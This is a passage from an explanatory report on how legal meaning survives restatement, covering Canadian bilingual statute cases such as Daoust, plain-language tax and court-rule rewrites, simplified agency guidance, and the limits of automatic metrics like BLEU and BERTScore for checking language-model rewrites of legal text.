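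Neither the parties nor the lower courts in *Mac* had consulted the French version. The Supreme Court afterwards changed its rules so that anyone citing a bilingual statute before it must supply both texts. Côté finds it paradoxical that bilingual laws exist to let people read the law in their own language, yet only people who read both can interpret it fully.

### *R v Daoust*: the missing words

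Claude Daoust and Éric Bois, who ran a pawn shop in Quebec City, bought goods from an undercover officer, believing they were stolen. Prosecutors charged them with laundering the proceeds of crime. Section 462.31 of the Criminal Code made it an offence to do certain things with such property in order to "conceal or convert" it. The English and French versions each listed these acts, shown below in a slightly different order.

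| English version | French version |
|---|---|
| uses | utilise |
| transfers the possession of | en transfère la possession |
| sends | envoie |
| delivers to any person or place | livre à une personne ou à un endroit |
| transports | transporte |
| transmits | enlève (removes) |
| alters | modifie |
| disposes of | aliène |
| or otherwise deals with | (nothing) |

"Transmits" and "enlève" don't match exactly, but the judges treated the lists as identical except for the last line. That line matters because buying stolen goods is a way of dealing with them but is hard to fit under any of the other verbs.

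According to the headnote to the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Daoust (C.) et al* (2004), neither version was ambiguous, but the English was broader than the French. The judges applied the rule and took the shared meaning to be the French list, which lacks the English catch-all.

At the third step, the judges found from the legislative history that Parliament had meant to criminalize every kind of dealing. The English version matched that intent, and the French version was a mistake. On the usual account of the rule, the judges should then have rejected the shared meaning.

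The Court followed the French version anyway. It said that it had to find the intent Parliament had expressed as well as the intent Parliament had pursued, and that the text had to be able to support that intent. Adopting the English version would have amounted to amending a clearly drafted law. The judges added that if courts could do that, accused people could not know the limits of their liability.

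The prosecution also argued that buying the goods was a "transfer of possession". The Supreme Court of Canada rejected this too and upheld the acquittals. It reasoned that the listed acts are done by a person who already controls the property, and that the seller, not the buyer, transfers possession.

The choice of version may have affected the outcome less than it appears, since the indictment alleged only a transfer of possession, which both versions list. McLaren observes that only the French text was strictly in issue, and that the Court went further because it considered the bilingual question worth settling. But the narrower text did determine what the offence covered. An English summary that described any dealing with stolen property as possible laundering would have matched the English statute but overstated the law. Parliament later amended the section in other respects, but the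 English wording reproduced by Criminal Notebook still has the catch-all.

The Court of Justice did the opposite in *Endendijk*, the case of the tethered calves, where the broader versions prevailed against the accused.

### Should the narrower version win?

Sullivan's *Some Problems with the Shared Meaning Rule* accepts the result in *Daoust* but not the reasoning. It distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the rule. Under the strong form, which the Court used, courts presume that Parliament intended the shared meaning whenever there is one. Under the weak form, they presume this only when one version is ambiguous and the other clear. If one version is clearly broad and the other clearly narrow, courts applying the weak form treat them as contradictory and go straight to ordinary interpretation.

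Sullivan's argument is about which readers would be unpleasantly surprised by a court's choice between the two versions. In *Tupper*, choosing the clear French version surprised nobody, because French readers could trust their text and English readers could see that theirs was open to two readings.

The situation is different when both versions look clear. Sullivan gives the example of a customs tariff that applied to "lobster" in English and "homard" in French. "Lobster" can include clawless species, but "homard" cannot. If courts adopt the narrower meaning, English-speaking fishers who invested in clawless lobster lose the protection they expected from the English version. If courts adopt the broader meaning, French-speaking fishers who stayed out of that business have missed an opportunity. Either way, one group is misled by the version it relied on, and identifying the meaning the two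 versions share does not help that group.

The strong form also conflicts with how Canadian courts usually interpret statutes. Under the *modern principle*, which the Supreme Court adopted in *Rizzo* (1998), judges read the words in their full context, together with the law's scheme and purpose and the intention of Parliament. Under the strong form, judges start with a presumption drawn from the wording and then decide whether purpose and context outweigh it. Where the evidence of purpose and context is weak, the presumption will probably decide the case. Michel Bastarache, who wrote the judgment in *Daoust* and later co-wrote a book defending the rule, replies that judges must still consider all the evidence of intent. Sullivan grants this but doubts that a presumption can be harmless. In *Daoust*, strong evidence of Parliament's intent failed to rebut the presumption.

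Sullivan argues that *Daoust* was right because the state can't fairly punish someone for relying on an official text it published. On this view, the state should bear the consequences of its own drafting mistakes, which usually favours the narrow version of a criminal law and the broad version of a law that grants benefits. This seems more convincing than a general preference for narrowness. An overly broad version of a criminal law may lead readers to avoid something lawful, which is less serious than going to prison for relying on an overly narrow one.

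In 2003, before *Daoust*, Salembier wanted to abandon the rule altogether. Suppose the English version of a law bans vehicles from a park and the French version bans motor vehicles. Either the instruction was "motor vehicles" and the English drafter missed a word, or it was "vehicles" and the French drafter assumed that this meant cars. The overlap between the texts can't show which happened. Salembier puts the odds at 50/50 when there is no other evidence, so always choosing the narrower version is no better than flipping a coin.

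Salembier also reviewed cases cited in books on bilingual interpretation. In 25 cases with a broad and a narrow version, courts chose the broad one 13 times and the narrow one 10 times. In the other two, they read an exception narrowly, which gave the main provision a broader reach. In 38 cases with a clear and an unclear version, they gave clarity as a reason 21 times and purported to apply the shared meaning rule only five times. Salembier concludes that courts should start with a presumption in favour of the clearer text and then interpret the statute in the ordinary way.

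The counts are only suggestive, because textbook authors choose cases that illustrate a point, and specialists can disagree about what a case decided. For example, Salembier lists *Deltonic*, the lobster case, among those in which the court chose the broad version, but Thorburn says the court chose the narrow one.

McLaren defends the rule as one guide among several and considers it reasonable to presume that two drafters meant to write the same law. They surely did, but that doesn't show which drafter succeeded. The coin-flip objection therefore still applies when one version is broader than the other. It has little force when only one version is ambiguous. In those cases, Salembier's preference for clarity usually leads to the same result as the rule. Côté, whose textbook the Court had relied on, also now sees no rational basis for automatically preferring the narrower meaning.

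### How later courts have used the rule

Courts still follow the rule but apply it less strictly. The Quebec Court of Appeal quoted Bastarache's version of the steps in *D.K. c. R.* (2009), according to a blog post on Quebec criminal law, *La démarche à suivre lorsque les versions anglaise et française d'une loi* (2025). Sullivan finds that courts in later judgments regularly accept that other evidence can rebut the presumption. Some courts also explain *Daoust* partly by the principle that they read criminal laws narrowly, which is closer to Sullivan's own justification.

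In *Khosa* (2009), the Supreme Court interpreted a provision on when the Federal Court can overturn decisions of federal bodies. The English version says that the Federal Court "may grant relief", while the French says that the measures "sont prises" (are taken), and the federal Interpretation Act treats a French verb in the present tense as imposing a duty. Justice Binnie, writing for the majority, found neither version ambiguous. He called linguistic analysis "the servant, not the master" and turned to context and purpose. Judges had long had discretion to refuse relief, and nothing suggested that Parliament wanted to remove it, so the English reading prevailed.

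Thorburn's account, published in July 2026, treats the rule as largely intact. Where both versions are clear, or both ambiguous, the shared meaning is still "normally" the narrower one, and Parliament's intention can still displace it. Thorburn classes *Khosa* as an absolute conflict, to which the rule doesn't apply. Thorburn also describes the middle stages of the analysis as options to consider rather than steps a court must follow in order. This leaves judges some freedom, because much depends on whether they call a difference a contradiction or a matter of breadth.

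Two language versions of a law can have equal authority without a shared meaning rule. Thorburn notes that Wales gives its English and Welsh texts the same status but has rejected the rule in favour of interpreting them by purpose.

### One statute, two legal systems

Canada also has two systems of private law, which covers matters such as property and contracts. Quebec uses civil law, based on a code, and the other provinces use common law, which judges developed case by case. *Bijuralism* is the coexistence of the two. Federal statutes often use private-law concepts without defining them, so the same statute has to work in both systems.

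Under sections 8.1 and 8.2 of the Interpretation Act, in force since 2001, a court uses the law of the province where the case arises if a federal law depends on a private-law concept and Parliament hasn't provided otherwise.

For example, a federal statute might say "mortgage" in English and "hypothèque" in French. Thorburn explains that judges in common-law provinces then apply the law of mortgages, while judges in Quebec apply the civil law of hypothecs. The two institutions have different rules, so the statute can produce different results in Toronto and Montreal. The drafters intended this difference between the versions, which would be a problem to solve under the shared meaning rule. A court that looked only for what a mortgage and a hypothec have in common might arrive at a concept that exists in neither system.

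Pairing English with common law terms and French with civil law terms doesn't serve everyone, because an English speaker in Montreal lives under civil law and a French speaker in Toronto lives under common law. Drafters can therefore put both systems' terms in each version, or use a term that belongs to neither. If Parliament wants one rule for the whole country, it can say so or use the vocabulary of only one system.

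Translating "hypothèque" as "mortgage" in a guide for English-speaking homeowners in Montreal matches the wording of the federal statute, but may lead readers to the wrong body of law. It would be better to use "hypothec" and explain it, even though most of the readers will never have seen the word.

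## What happened when lawmakers rewrote laws in plain language?

When a legislature rewrites a statute in plain language, it repeals the old wording and enacts new wording in the same language, usually promising that the law's effect will stay the same. The paraphrase becomes the authoritative text, including any mistakes in it. Judges also lose a safeguard they have with Canadian statutes, whose English and French versions are both in force and can be compared when they differ.

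### How the rewriters worked

The United Kingdom's Tax Law Rewrite began in 1996 and led to seven Acts between 2001 and 2010. Its drafters published draft clauses for comment, and a committee of both Houses of Parliament examined the bills. The drafters tried to keep the law the same apart from minor changes, each of which they listed in the explanatory notes.

New Zealand rewrote its income tax law over a similar period. *Introduction and summary of the act*, by Inland Revenue, the country's tax department, describes four stages. Parliament reordered and renumbered the old Act in 1994, then replaced the core provisions in 1996, the rules on income, deductions and timing in 2004, and the rest in the Income Tax Act 2007. Officials published drafts and consulted accountants and lawyers at several points. Parliament listed its intended changes in a schedule, so any other difference in effect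 was presumably a mistake. Independent studies generally found the 2004 Act easier to read and understand than its predecessor.

New terminology could still lead someone comparing the old and new Acts to match the wrong payments. The 2007 Act renamed "family support" as "family tax credit". The previous Act had used "family tax credit" for a different payment, which became the "minimum family tax credit".

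Committees of judges, lawyers and professors draft five sets of procedural rules for the US federal courts. They have now reworded, or "restyled", all five: the appellate rules in 1998, the criminal rules in 2002, the civil rules in 2007, the evidence rules in 2011 and the bankruptcy rules in 2024. Kimble (2025), a drafting consultant on the project since 2000, describes the work in *Redrafting All the Federal Court Rules*.

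For each set, drafting experts wrote the first version. The reporter, a law professor who specialized in the subject, then wrote a detailed memo on every change that might affect the law. The experts revised their draft, and several committees reviewed it before and after public comment. For the first seven Civil Rules alone, the reporter and another professor each sent Kimble memos of 30 to 40 pages.

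The committees also agreed on how to settle disagreements. The drafting experts had the final say on changes that affected only style, even when committee members disliked the result. But if even a small minority of the committee thought a change affected substance, the minority usually prevailed. This made changes easier to block than to make, which is sensible when altering a rule would do more harm than leaving a sentence awkward.

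The committees resolved an ambiguity when they were fairly sure what the rule meant, and otherwise left it in place. For example, Civil Rule 59(a) allowed a new trial "for any reason for which a new trial has heretofore been granted". "Heretofore" could mean before 1937, when the rule was first adopted, or before the present case, so the committees kept the word. Someone simplifying the rule in the ordinary way would probably have removed it as old-fashioned, and might have committed the rule to one meaning without anyone noticing.

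### What counted as a change of substance

The Evidence Rules govern what a judge or jury may hear and see at trial. The committee that restyled them needed a way to tell style from substance, and its final test appears in the materials for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Symposium on the Restyled Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011). The committee treated a change as substantive if it met any one of these conditions:

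1. Given how courts in any circuit (a region of the federal appeals courts) currently applied the rule, the change could produce a different ruling on whether evidence is admissible. Making the standard for admitting evidence stricter or looser would be an example.
2. Given current practice in any circuit, the change could affect the procedure for reaching that ruling, such as the deadline for objecting or whether the judge has to hold a hearing.
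3. The change would reorganize a rule in a way that altered how courts and litigants had approached and argued about admissibility. Merging Rules 104(a) and 104(b), which deal with different kinds of preliminary question, would do this.
4. The change would alter a "sacred phrase", meaning one so familiar that replacing it would unduly disrupt practice and expectations. The committee's examples were "unfair prejudice" and "truth of the matter asserted".

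The first condition is close to this report's definition of meaning drift, since both depend on whether any case could come out differently. The reference to "any circuit" makes it stricter. Courts in different regions sometimes read the same words differently, so a rewording that matches one region's reading would change the law in another.

The third and fourth conditions can block a rewording even if it would never change a ruling. Courts have spent decades deciding what "unfair prejudice" covers. "Unjust harm" might mean the same to an ordinary reader, but lawyers could not be sure that the old decisions still applied. In an earlier version of the test, given in Hinkle's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2010), the third condition covered only changes that "fundamentally" altered how people thought about a rule. The final version dropped that word, which protected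 more of the existing structure.

Protecting familiar phrases often preserves the ones that newcomers find hardest. Kathryn Schaffzin argued in a 2010 article that the committee should restyle the sacred phrases too. The committee did replace one very familiar term, "admissions", partly because people confused it with a separate rule about statements against a person's own interest. In its note, published by U.S. Courts, the committee said it intended no change in how the rule applied.

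One example of the restyling is Rule 609(d), which governs whether a lawyer can use a witness's juvenile record to attack the witness's credibility.

| Element | Old rule | Restyled rule |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | "generally not admissible" | "admissible under this rule only if" four conditions are met |
| Type of case | The court "may, however, in a criminal case allow" it | "it is offered in a criminal case" |
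| Whose record | A witness "other than the accused" | A witness "other than the defendant" |
| Comparison with adults | An adult's conviction "would be admissible to attack the credibility" of that adult | An adult's conviction "would be admissible to attack the adult's credibility" |
| Need for the evidence | "the court is satisfied" that a fair decision requires it | The evidence "is necessary to fairly determine guilt or innocence" |

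The new version is much easier to use as a checklist. But the old rule used "may" to give the judge an explicit choice, whereas the new one relies on "only if". Strictly, "only if" sets minimum conditions and does not oblige a judge to admit a record that meets all four, but a hurried reader could easily miss this. The new version also omits the phrase "the court is satisfied". Rule 104(a) still leaves the decision to the judge, but someone who compared only the two versions of Rule 609(d) would not know that.

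The committee received 19 public comments on the restyled Federal Rules of Evidence. Only the Federal Magistrate Judges Association doubted that the project was worthwhile. Justia's *The Re-Styled Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011) quotes Judge Robert Hinkle, who chaired the committee, promising that a judge or lawyer would get the right result from either the old or the restyled version.

### The changes New Zealand did not intend

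New Zealand's experience reveals more about mistakes because the government asked people to report them. In 2003 a parliamentary committee warned that unintended changes might occur despite the drafters' best efforts. The government assigned the Rewrite Advisory Panel, a group of tax specialists from the professions and government, to review them.

The Rewrite Advisory Panel's *Panel statement RAP 002* (2007) explains how suspected changes in the law were handled. Anyone could submit one, and submitters were asked on the form to interpret the old and new provisions and give practical examples of the difference. Tax officials then researched both versions, and the Panel decided whether the law had changed. The government could restore the old effect, retrospectively if necessary, or keep the new one.

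By June 2014 the Panel had completed 176 submissions and recommended legislative correction for about 80% of them, or roughly 140, according to Inland Revenue's *Rewrite panel to be disestablished* (2014). The Panel had also agreed to another 500 minor amendments.

These figures are not an error rate, because some of the corrections only made a provision clearer without changing its effect, and the Panel could not count changes that nobody reported. But the 2007 Act was about 2,800 pages long, and drafters, officials, accountants, lawyers and a parliamentary committee had the chance to check it. Inland Revenue's *Drafting issues* calls the large, temporary rise in corrective amendments an inevitable consequence of the rewrite.

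The mistakes resemble those that translators and language models make. The examples below come from two Inland Revenue notices, both titled *Rewrite amendments*.

| Subject | Old effect | Effect after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in a bank's tax group | A company qualified through common ownership or through shared accounts | It needed both |
| Dividends in an employee share scheme | The trustee could not use them to repay the employee's loan | The employee could not use them to repay the loan |
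| Tax withheld from interest and similar payments | A payer who had made reasonable enquiries and believed the recipient lived abroad had a defence | The defence applied only if the recipient really did live abroad |
| Income used to calculate family payments | An adjustment applied to certain old depreciation on buildings | The adjustment was missing |
| Foreign life insurance companies | The calculation used the company's accounting profit or loss | It used the company's "net income" or "net loss" |

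The seemingly minor change to the withholding rule made the defence useless. A payer needs the defence only when the recipient turns out to live in New Zealand, and the new wording excluded that situation.

Some of the trouble arose because the drafters added information. The old Act did not define "natural resource", so they supplied a definition that included land. An ordinary payment to a foreign owner for a right of way might therefore have become subject to withholding tax. Parliament later narrowed the provision to payments for things such as minerals and plant material.

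Sometimes the old law already didn't make sense. One provision let investors use a simplified calculation if they had held a foreign investment for at least 12 months, but required them to choose it for the tax year in which they bought the investment. The drafters resolved the conflict by dropping both conditions. Parliament later restored the 12-month condition because that was the original policy.

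Several of these errors dated from the 2004 Act, and Parliament enacted them again in 2007 after another full round of drafting and consultation failed to catch them. A reviewer who compares a text only with the previous version will miss any mistake that both contain.

The Panel also rejected differences that had no legal effect. Inland Revenue's *Summary of unintended legislative change submissions* (2006) describes a complaint about a comma after the last item, "roading", in a list of types of land development. The submitter argued that the comma disconnected the list from a requirement about major projects, so expensive earthworks alone could make a land sale taxable. The Panel found no change. Another submitter complained that the sale of a family trust's rental property had become taxable because one of the children was now a builder. That was a real change, but Parliament had intended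 it and listed it in a schedule.

The government disbanded the Panel in December 2014, seven years after the final Act. Inland Revenue's *Rewrite panel now disestablished* (2014) adds that the department would continue to deal with unintended changes as part of its ordinary work.

### *Fleming Foods*: when a mistake becomes the law

Texas has been reorganizing and rewording its statutes topic by topic since 1963. *Tex. Tax Code Section 101.001*, reproduced on Public.Law, describes the program as a revision "without substantive change".

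Fleming Foods had paid sales tax to its suppliers, who passed the money on to the state. When Fleming applied for a refund, officials refused. The old statute allowed refunds only to those who had paid the state directly. The reworded statute lacked that limit, although the legislature had not meant to remove it. At the Texas Supreme Court's hearing in *Fleming Foods v. Sharp* (1998), Fleming's lawyer told the judges that the lower courts had still ruled against the company because it had paid through its suppliers.

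The Texas Supreme Court reversed this in *Fleming Foods of Texas, Inc. v. Rylander* (1999). Justice Owen explained that the Code allowed an indirect taxpayer to seek a refund without first having the supplier sign over its own right to one. The new wording was clear, so it prevailed over both the old statute and the promise that nothing had changed.

The decision rests on a concern for people who read the current law. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, an advocacy group, quotes a 1922 Texas precedent that described the original Acts as "for all practical purposes inaccessible to the average citizen". If the old wording could override clear new wording, nobody could trust the Code without searching repealed laws. The EU's Court of Justice had a similar concern when it let two Romanian companies keep aid they had received under a mistranslated regulation.

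In *Fleming Foods* the state bore the consequences of its own drafting mistake, as Sullivan recommends for Canada's bilingual statutes. But the court relied on the clarity of the text, not on who made the mistake, so the same reasoning could also hurt taxpayers if a rewrite accidentally removed one of their rights.

Texas lawmakers objected in a 2001 bill that, according to the Texas Legislature's summary, called the decision inconsistent with the legislature's clear and repeated intent. But the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis C.S.H.B. 4126*, written for another bill in 2009, reports that government agencies and other courts had been following the decision ever since.

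### Clauses that preserve the old meaning

A legislature can tell courts in advance what to do if a rewrite seems to change the law. Section ZA 3 of New Zealand Legislation's *Income Tax Act 2007* (2007) states that Parliament intends the rewritten provisions to have the same effect as the old ones. If a new provision is unclear or leads to an absurd result, the reader must use the old wording to find the correct meaning. The clause does not cover changes Parliament listed as intended, or provisions it amends later.

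ZA 3 offers little help when the new wording is clear but wrong. The Rewrite Advisory Panel told taxpayers to apply an unambiguous provision even if it appeared to contain an unintended change. "And" is not ambiguous just because the old Act used "or". A company affected by such an error therefore had to ask the Panel for a correction and hope that Parliament would make the correction retrospective.

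New Zealand's *Taxation (Core Provisions) Act 1996* replaced "profits or gains" with "amount" in one section. Because "amount" could include money that is not profit, Parliament added that it did not intend the new word by itself to change anyone's tax liability.

Australia has a general rule for its federal statutes in section 15AC of the Acts Interpretation Act, headed "Changes to style not to affect meaning" (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). When a later Act appears to express the same idea as an earlier one in different words for the sake of clarity, courts must not treat the ideas as different merely because the words are. This reverses the usual assumption that a new term refers to something new.

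| Approach | When the old meaning matters | What happens if the new wording is clear but mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Tax Code, as applied in *Fleming Foods* | When the new wording leaves room for doubt | The new wording prevails |
| New Zealand, section ZA 3 | When the new wording is unclear or absurd | The new wording generally applies until Parliament corrects it |
| Australia, section 15AC | When the two Acts appear to express the same idea | The court must decide whether the idea is still the same |
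| Texas bill of 2001 | Whenever the legislature intended no change | The old meaning prevails |

Section 15AC might not have changed the result in *Fleming Foods*, because the clause works better when a rewrite substitutes synonyms than when it omits words. The state would have had to show that "anyone who paid the tax" and "anyone who paid the tax directly to the state" expressed the same idea, which was the point in dispute.

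The 2001 bill would have protected the old meaning most fully, but the people the rewrite was supposed to help would have had to check even a clear provision against a repealed one. New Zealand's compromise seems better, as long as a body like the Panel exists to find mistakes and Parliament is willing to fix them.

New Zealand has since added a check before enactment. According to Scoop's *Statute revision bill certifier appointed*, certifiers review bills that reword older statutes and approve them only if they do not change the law's substantive effect.

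### Was restyling worth the risk?

In *Against (Mere) Restyling* (Notre Dame Law Review, 2006), law professor Edward Hartnett opposed restyling the Civil Rules, mainly because he thought the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Lawyers and judges had already learned what the old rules meant. New wording gives litigants a reason to argue that something has changed, while a project that promises to leave the substance alone can offer only greater clarity in return.

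Reissuing a rule can have legal effects even if every word stays the same. The *Supersession Memorandum* (2006), an official paper on the Civil Rules project, discusses a law under which a new court rule overrides earlier conflicting statutes, and a later statute overrides the rule. If Congress had passed a statute in 1990 that overrode a court rule from 1938, reissuing the rule in 2007 would make it the newer of the two, and it might then override the statute. The committee dealt with this by adding Rule 86(b), so that reissuing the rules would not change which law counts as newer.

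Kimble replies that the old wording also caused problems. The old Civil Rules used "cause", "good cause" and "good cause shown" in different places, so readers had to work out whether the differences mattered. Kimble counted 33, 31, 18 and 28 drafting faults in four evidence rules picked more or less at random. Kimble says fears of unintended changes proved unwarranted, because only a few of the hundreds of restyled rules needed adjustment. Hinkle adds that some opponents of the earlier projects later accepted that the new rules were better.

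Both men helped to run the project, and Kimble gives no figure for the adjustments. The American courts also had no equivalent of New Zealand's Panel to invite complaints and publish the results. Every restyled evidence rule has a note stating that the restyling was not intended to change rulings, so a judge who noticed a difference had good reason to read the new rule as if it were the old one. Mistakes handled this way would do no harm, but they would also go uncounted.

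Still, Kimble seems right that a rewrite can work when specialists check every sentence and a minority can block a doubtful change. It helps that the main readers of court rules are lawyers and judges, who know the earlier decisions. Kimble's team wrote for law students and other first-time readers in the profession. The team did not try to make the rules accessible to the general public, which would have meant adding detail to many of them.

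### Simplexity: simple explanations of complicated law

Tax offices usually leave the law as it is and explain it in a leaflet or on a website. This avoids the problem in *Fleming Foods*, because a mistake in a leaflet does not amend the statute. The law also still contains any complexity that the leaflet leaves out.

In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2017) study how publications by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American federal tax agency, explain tax law. They define simplexity as explaining the law clearly and simply without pointing out its underlying complexity or reducing it through formal changes. In the University of Miami's *Smart Takes* (2016), they contrast simplexity with real simplification, which would remove complexity from the law itself.

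Simplexity takes several forms. An agency might state its own view of a disputed question as if everyone agreed, so readers don't learn that a court might decide otherwise. It might add a gloss, meaning a condition or explanation that isn't in the law. Revenu Québec's definition of a road vehicle, which adds a condition about registration, looks like a gloss. Or the agency might leave out an exception.

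The American tax rules on selling a home show how leaving out an exception can cost a reader money. An unmarried owner can generally exclude up to $250,000 of profit from taxable income after owning the home and living in it for at least two of the previous five years. Someone who has to sell sooner because of a distant new job can still exclude part of that amount, in proportion to their time in the home, so the limit after one year is $125,000.

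If a leaflet gave only the two-year rule, an owner who moved for work after a year and made a $60,000 profit would conclude that all of it was taxable, although none of it was. The owner would pay too much tax even though every sentence in the leaflet was true of most sellers.

Blank and Osofsky found that errors in the simplified explanations sometimes favor the government and sometimes taxpayers. For example, an omitted restriction might lead people to claim a deduction the law doesn't allow. Whether a taxpayer may rely on generous official guidance is a separate legal question.

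Agencies understandably leave things out of their guidance, because a guide that covered every exception would be as hard to use as the law it explained. Cauble (2019) notes that the IRS might keep its guidance short by omitting details, caveats and exceptions when the law is too complex. Blank and Osofsky likewise describe a trade-off between representing the law accurately and making it understandable. The same trade-off applies when a language model is asked for a short explanation of a statute.

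But a guide can mention that an exception exists without explaining it in full. The home-sale leaflet could add, "If you sold early because of work, health or an unforeseen event, you may still qualify for a partial exclusion." The owner who moved for work would then know to check the exception before paying tax on the $60,000.

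## Can comparing two texts show that legal meaning survived?

The American committees that restyled the federal court rules had specialists check every sentence. No publisher could afford that for every leaflet or translation a language model produces, so developers use programs that compare the authoritative text with the restatement and return a score.

Changing a single word shows what these programs measure. Consider this invented clause:

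> The insured must notify the insurer in writing.

Replacing "must" with "may" removes a duty but changes only one word. Language models could plausibly make this mistake. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) finds that AI-generated text uses words of obligation less often than human writing in every comparison, though this doesn't show how often models lose a "must" when they reword a law.

### Counting shared words

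A *similarity metric* is a program that scores how alike two texts are by comparing their words or numerical representations of their content. BLEU, long the usual metric for machine translation, calculates what share of the new text's words also occur in the comparison text. It does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, then takes the geometric mean of the four results. It lowers the score if the new text is shorter than the comparison text.

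The "may" version of the clause shares 7 of its 8 single words with the original, 5 of its 7 two-word sequences, 3 of its 6 three-word sequences and 2 of its 5 four-word sequences. The fourth root of the product of these fractions gives a BLEU score of 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 1. A leaflet that correctly stated the duty as "You have to give us written notice" would share no words with the original and score 0, so BLEU gives a higher score to the version that abolishes the duty.

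The problem also occurs outside law. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference sentence is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

To score a translation, BLEU needs a human translation to compare it with, because it can't match words across languages. The human translation may be wrong. If someone had used the official Dutch text of the EU directive on calves for the comparison, a machine translation that correctly used a general word for "tether" would have lost points for not saying "chain".

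*Token Jaccard* is an even simpler measure of overlap. It divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words that occur in either. For the "must" and "may" clauses, that is 6 divided by 8, or 0.75. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

### Comparing numerical representations

Newer similarity metrics can recognize synonyms because they compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent words or sentences. Words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Some metrics compute one embedding for each whole text and compare the two.

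BERTScore, the metric that Zhang and colleagues introduced, works token by token. A language model called BERT computes an embedding for every token in its context. The program then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text:

Recall is the average, across all tokens in the original, of each token's highest cosine similarity with any token in the new text. Precision is the same average across all tokens in the new text, each compared with the tokens in the original.

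Omissions tend to lower recall and additions tend to lower precision. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two.

In the example, "must" would probably pair with "may", because both are the same kind of verb in the same position. If this pair matched at 0.90 and the seven unchanged words each matched at 0.99, the average would be 0.98. The word that changes the legal meaning makes up only an eighth of the score here, and would make up a fortieth in a 40-word clause.

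BERTScore can optionally give rare words more weight, which could make the problem worse for law. Weights calculated from a collection of statutes would make "must" count for very little, because it would occur in so many sentences.

BERTScore values also cluster near the top of the scale. Zhang and colleagues measured the average score *b* of randomly paired sentences and rescaled each score as (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*). This makes the numbers easier to read but does not change which of two texts scores higher.

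BERTScore matched human judgments better than older metrics did on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, so these limits don't make it a bad metric for its original purpose. But finding one reversed clause is a different task from deciding which system translates better on average.

*FOLBench* (2026), a test suite for logical errors in answers, attributes the weakness to these metrics treating meaning as a continuous quantity, whereas a duty either exists or doesn't. Metrics that compare diagrams of a sentence's concepts and relations may not solve the problem either. In one common type of diagram, a "not" is just one label on one concept, so two diagrams that differ only by a "not" overlap almost completely despite having opposite meanings.

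In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) instead trained a model to predict the scores people would give a translation. The model computes embeddings of the source text, the machine translation and a human translation, then predicts a score from how the machine translation's embedding differs from the other two.

COMET's scoring depends on the human scores used to train it. One version learned from how much people had to edit each translation to correct it. In an eight-word sentence, correcting "may" to "must" takes only one edit, so the error counts as small. Another version learned from error reports in which a critical error weighed ten times as much as a minor one. That weighting could train a model to score a translation very low for one wrong word, but the examples came from customer support chats, where few errors change anyone's legal duties.

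### Testing whether each text follows from the other

An *entailment test* is a program that checks whether one text follows from another. Running it in both directions can reveal what the restatement added, which doesn't follow from the original, and what it left out, which doesn't follow from the restatement.

Running the test in only one direction could miss the change from "must" to "may". Someone who has to give notice is normally also allowed to give it, so "may notify" arguably follows from "must notify". The reverse does not hold, so taking the lower of the two scores exposes the change.

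In *MENLI*, Chen and Eger (2022) argue that a good translation should be equivalent to the human reference translation, not merely similar to it. They note that "5 Ukrainian soldiers wounded in Russia" closely resembles "50000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine". They tested whether metrics scored a faithful paraphrase with different wording above a nearly identical text containing an error, such as a wrong number or an added "not". BLEU and BERTScore performed at or below chance. Entailment programs did much better, although they were weaker than the standard metrics at judging ordinary translation quality. Combining the two kinds of metric improved results on both kinds of test.

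Chen and Eger note that entailment programs often learn superficial cues from their training data instead of logical relationships. The programs are also awkward to use on summaries, which leave things out on purpose. A leaflet that covers only the common cases will always fail the test for omissions, and a person still has to decide whether the omissions matter.

### Asking a language model to grade

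A *model judge* is a language model prompted to grade a restatement against its source. SwiLTra-Judge, for example, grades translations of Swiss legal texts. The prompt usually contains both texts and a rubric, or scoring instructions. A capable model can detect that "must" has become "may", but the grade also depends on how many points the rubric deducts for that change.

Model judges can agree with people most of the time and still make errors that matter in law. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used a language model to mark answers to questions about Korean statutes, and the model agreed with human evaluators 88.3% of the time. But it often accepted generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense. An answer that doesn't name the responsible ministry loses part of its legal meaning because it doesn't identify who has to act. The model also tended to reject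 answers that were more specific than the official one, because it treated the official answer as complete.

### How five law students rated 297 insurance clauses

Researchers usually validate automatic scores by checking how closely they match human ratings, but a rating rubric written for ordinary text may not suit legal text. The rubric in *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German, lets a writer omit "only the least important details". In the theft policy discussed earlier, the exception for serious illness might look like such a detail because few customers ever need it, but it determines whether those few get paid.

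Beauchemin and colleagues created FrJUDGE, the first collection of human ratings of legal meaning in any language. They took 297 difficult passages from two standard Quebec insurance forms, one for cars and one for homes. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, simplified each passage with a short instruction to preserve its meaning. Five law students at Université Laval, all native French speakers in at least their second year, then compared each simplification with its original. They had up to five minutes per pair and did not see the rest of the policy.

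The students rated legal meaning from 1 to 10 in stages. They began by identifying the type of clause, such as a definition, an exclusion or a duty of the insured. They then chose one of three brackets: accurate (7 to 10), seemingly imprecise (2 to 6) or off-track (1). Finally, they started from the top of the bracket and deducted one point for each error. The rubric listed four types of error:

- A *hallucination* is a fact that the original does not contain, such as cover for an extra risk.
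- An *omission* leaves out something essential, such as the maximum payment.
- A *consistency* error uses more than one plain word for the same legal term.
- A *confusion* contradicts the original, for example on when the insured must report a claim.

The top score meant only that the legal meaning "tends to be preserved", because most of the students were reluctant to call two texts equivalent.

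Under this rubric, the score for a change from "must" to "may" depends mostly on which bracket the student chooses. A student who counts one confusion gives the clause 9 if they find it accurate overall and 5 if they find it imprecise. A student who finds it off-track gives it 1.

Some of the simplifications were also hard to judge. One original passage changed an exclusion "under the following conditions", which GPT-4 Turbo rewrote as "under certain conditions". The new wording no longer indicates that a list of conditions follows, so readers have to guess where the conditions are. But a student who saw only that passage could not see the list anyway.

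#### How much the students disagreed

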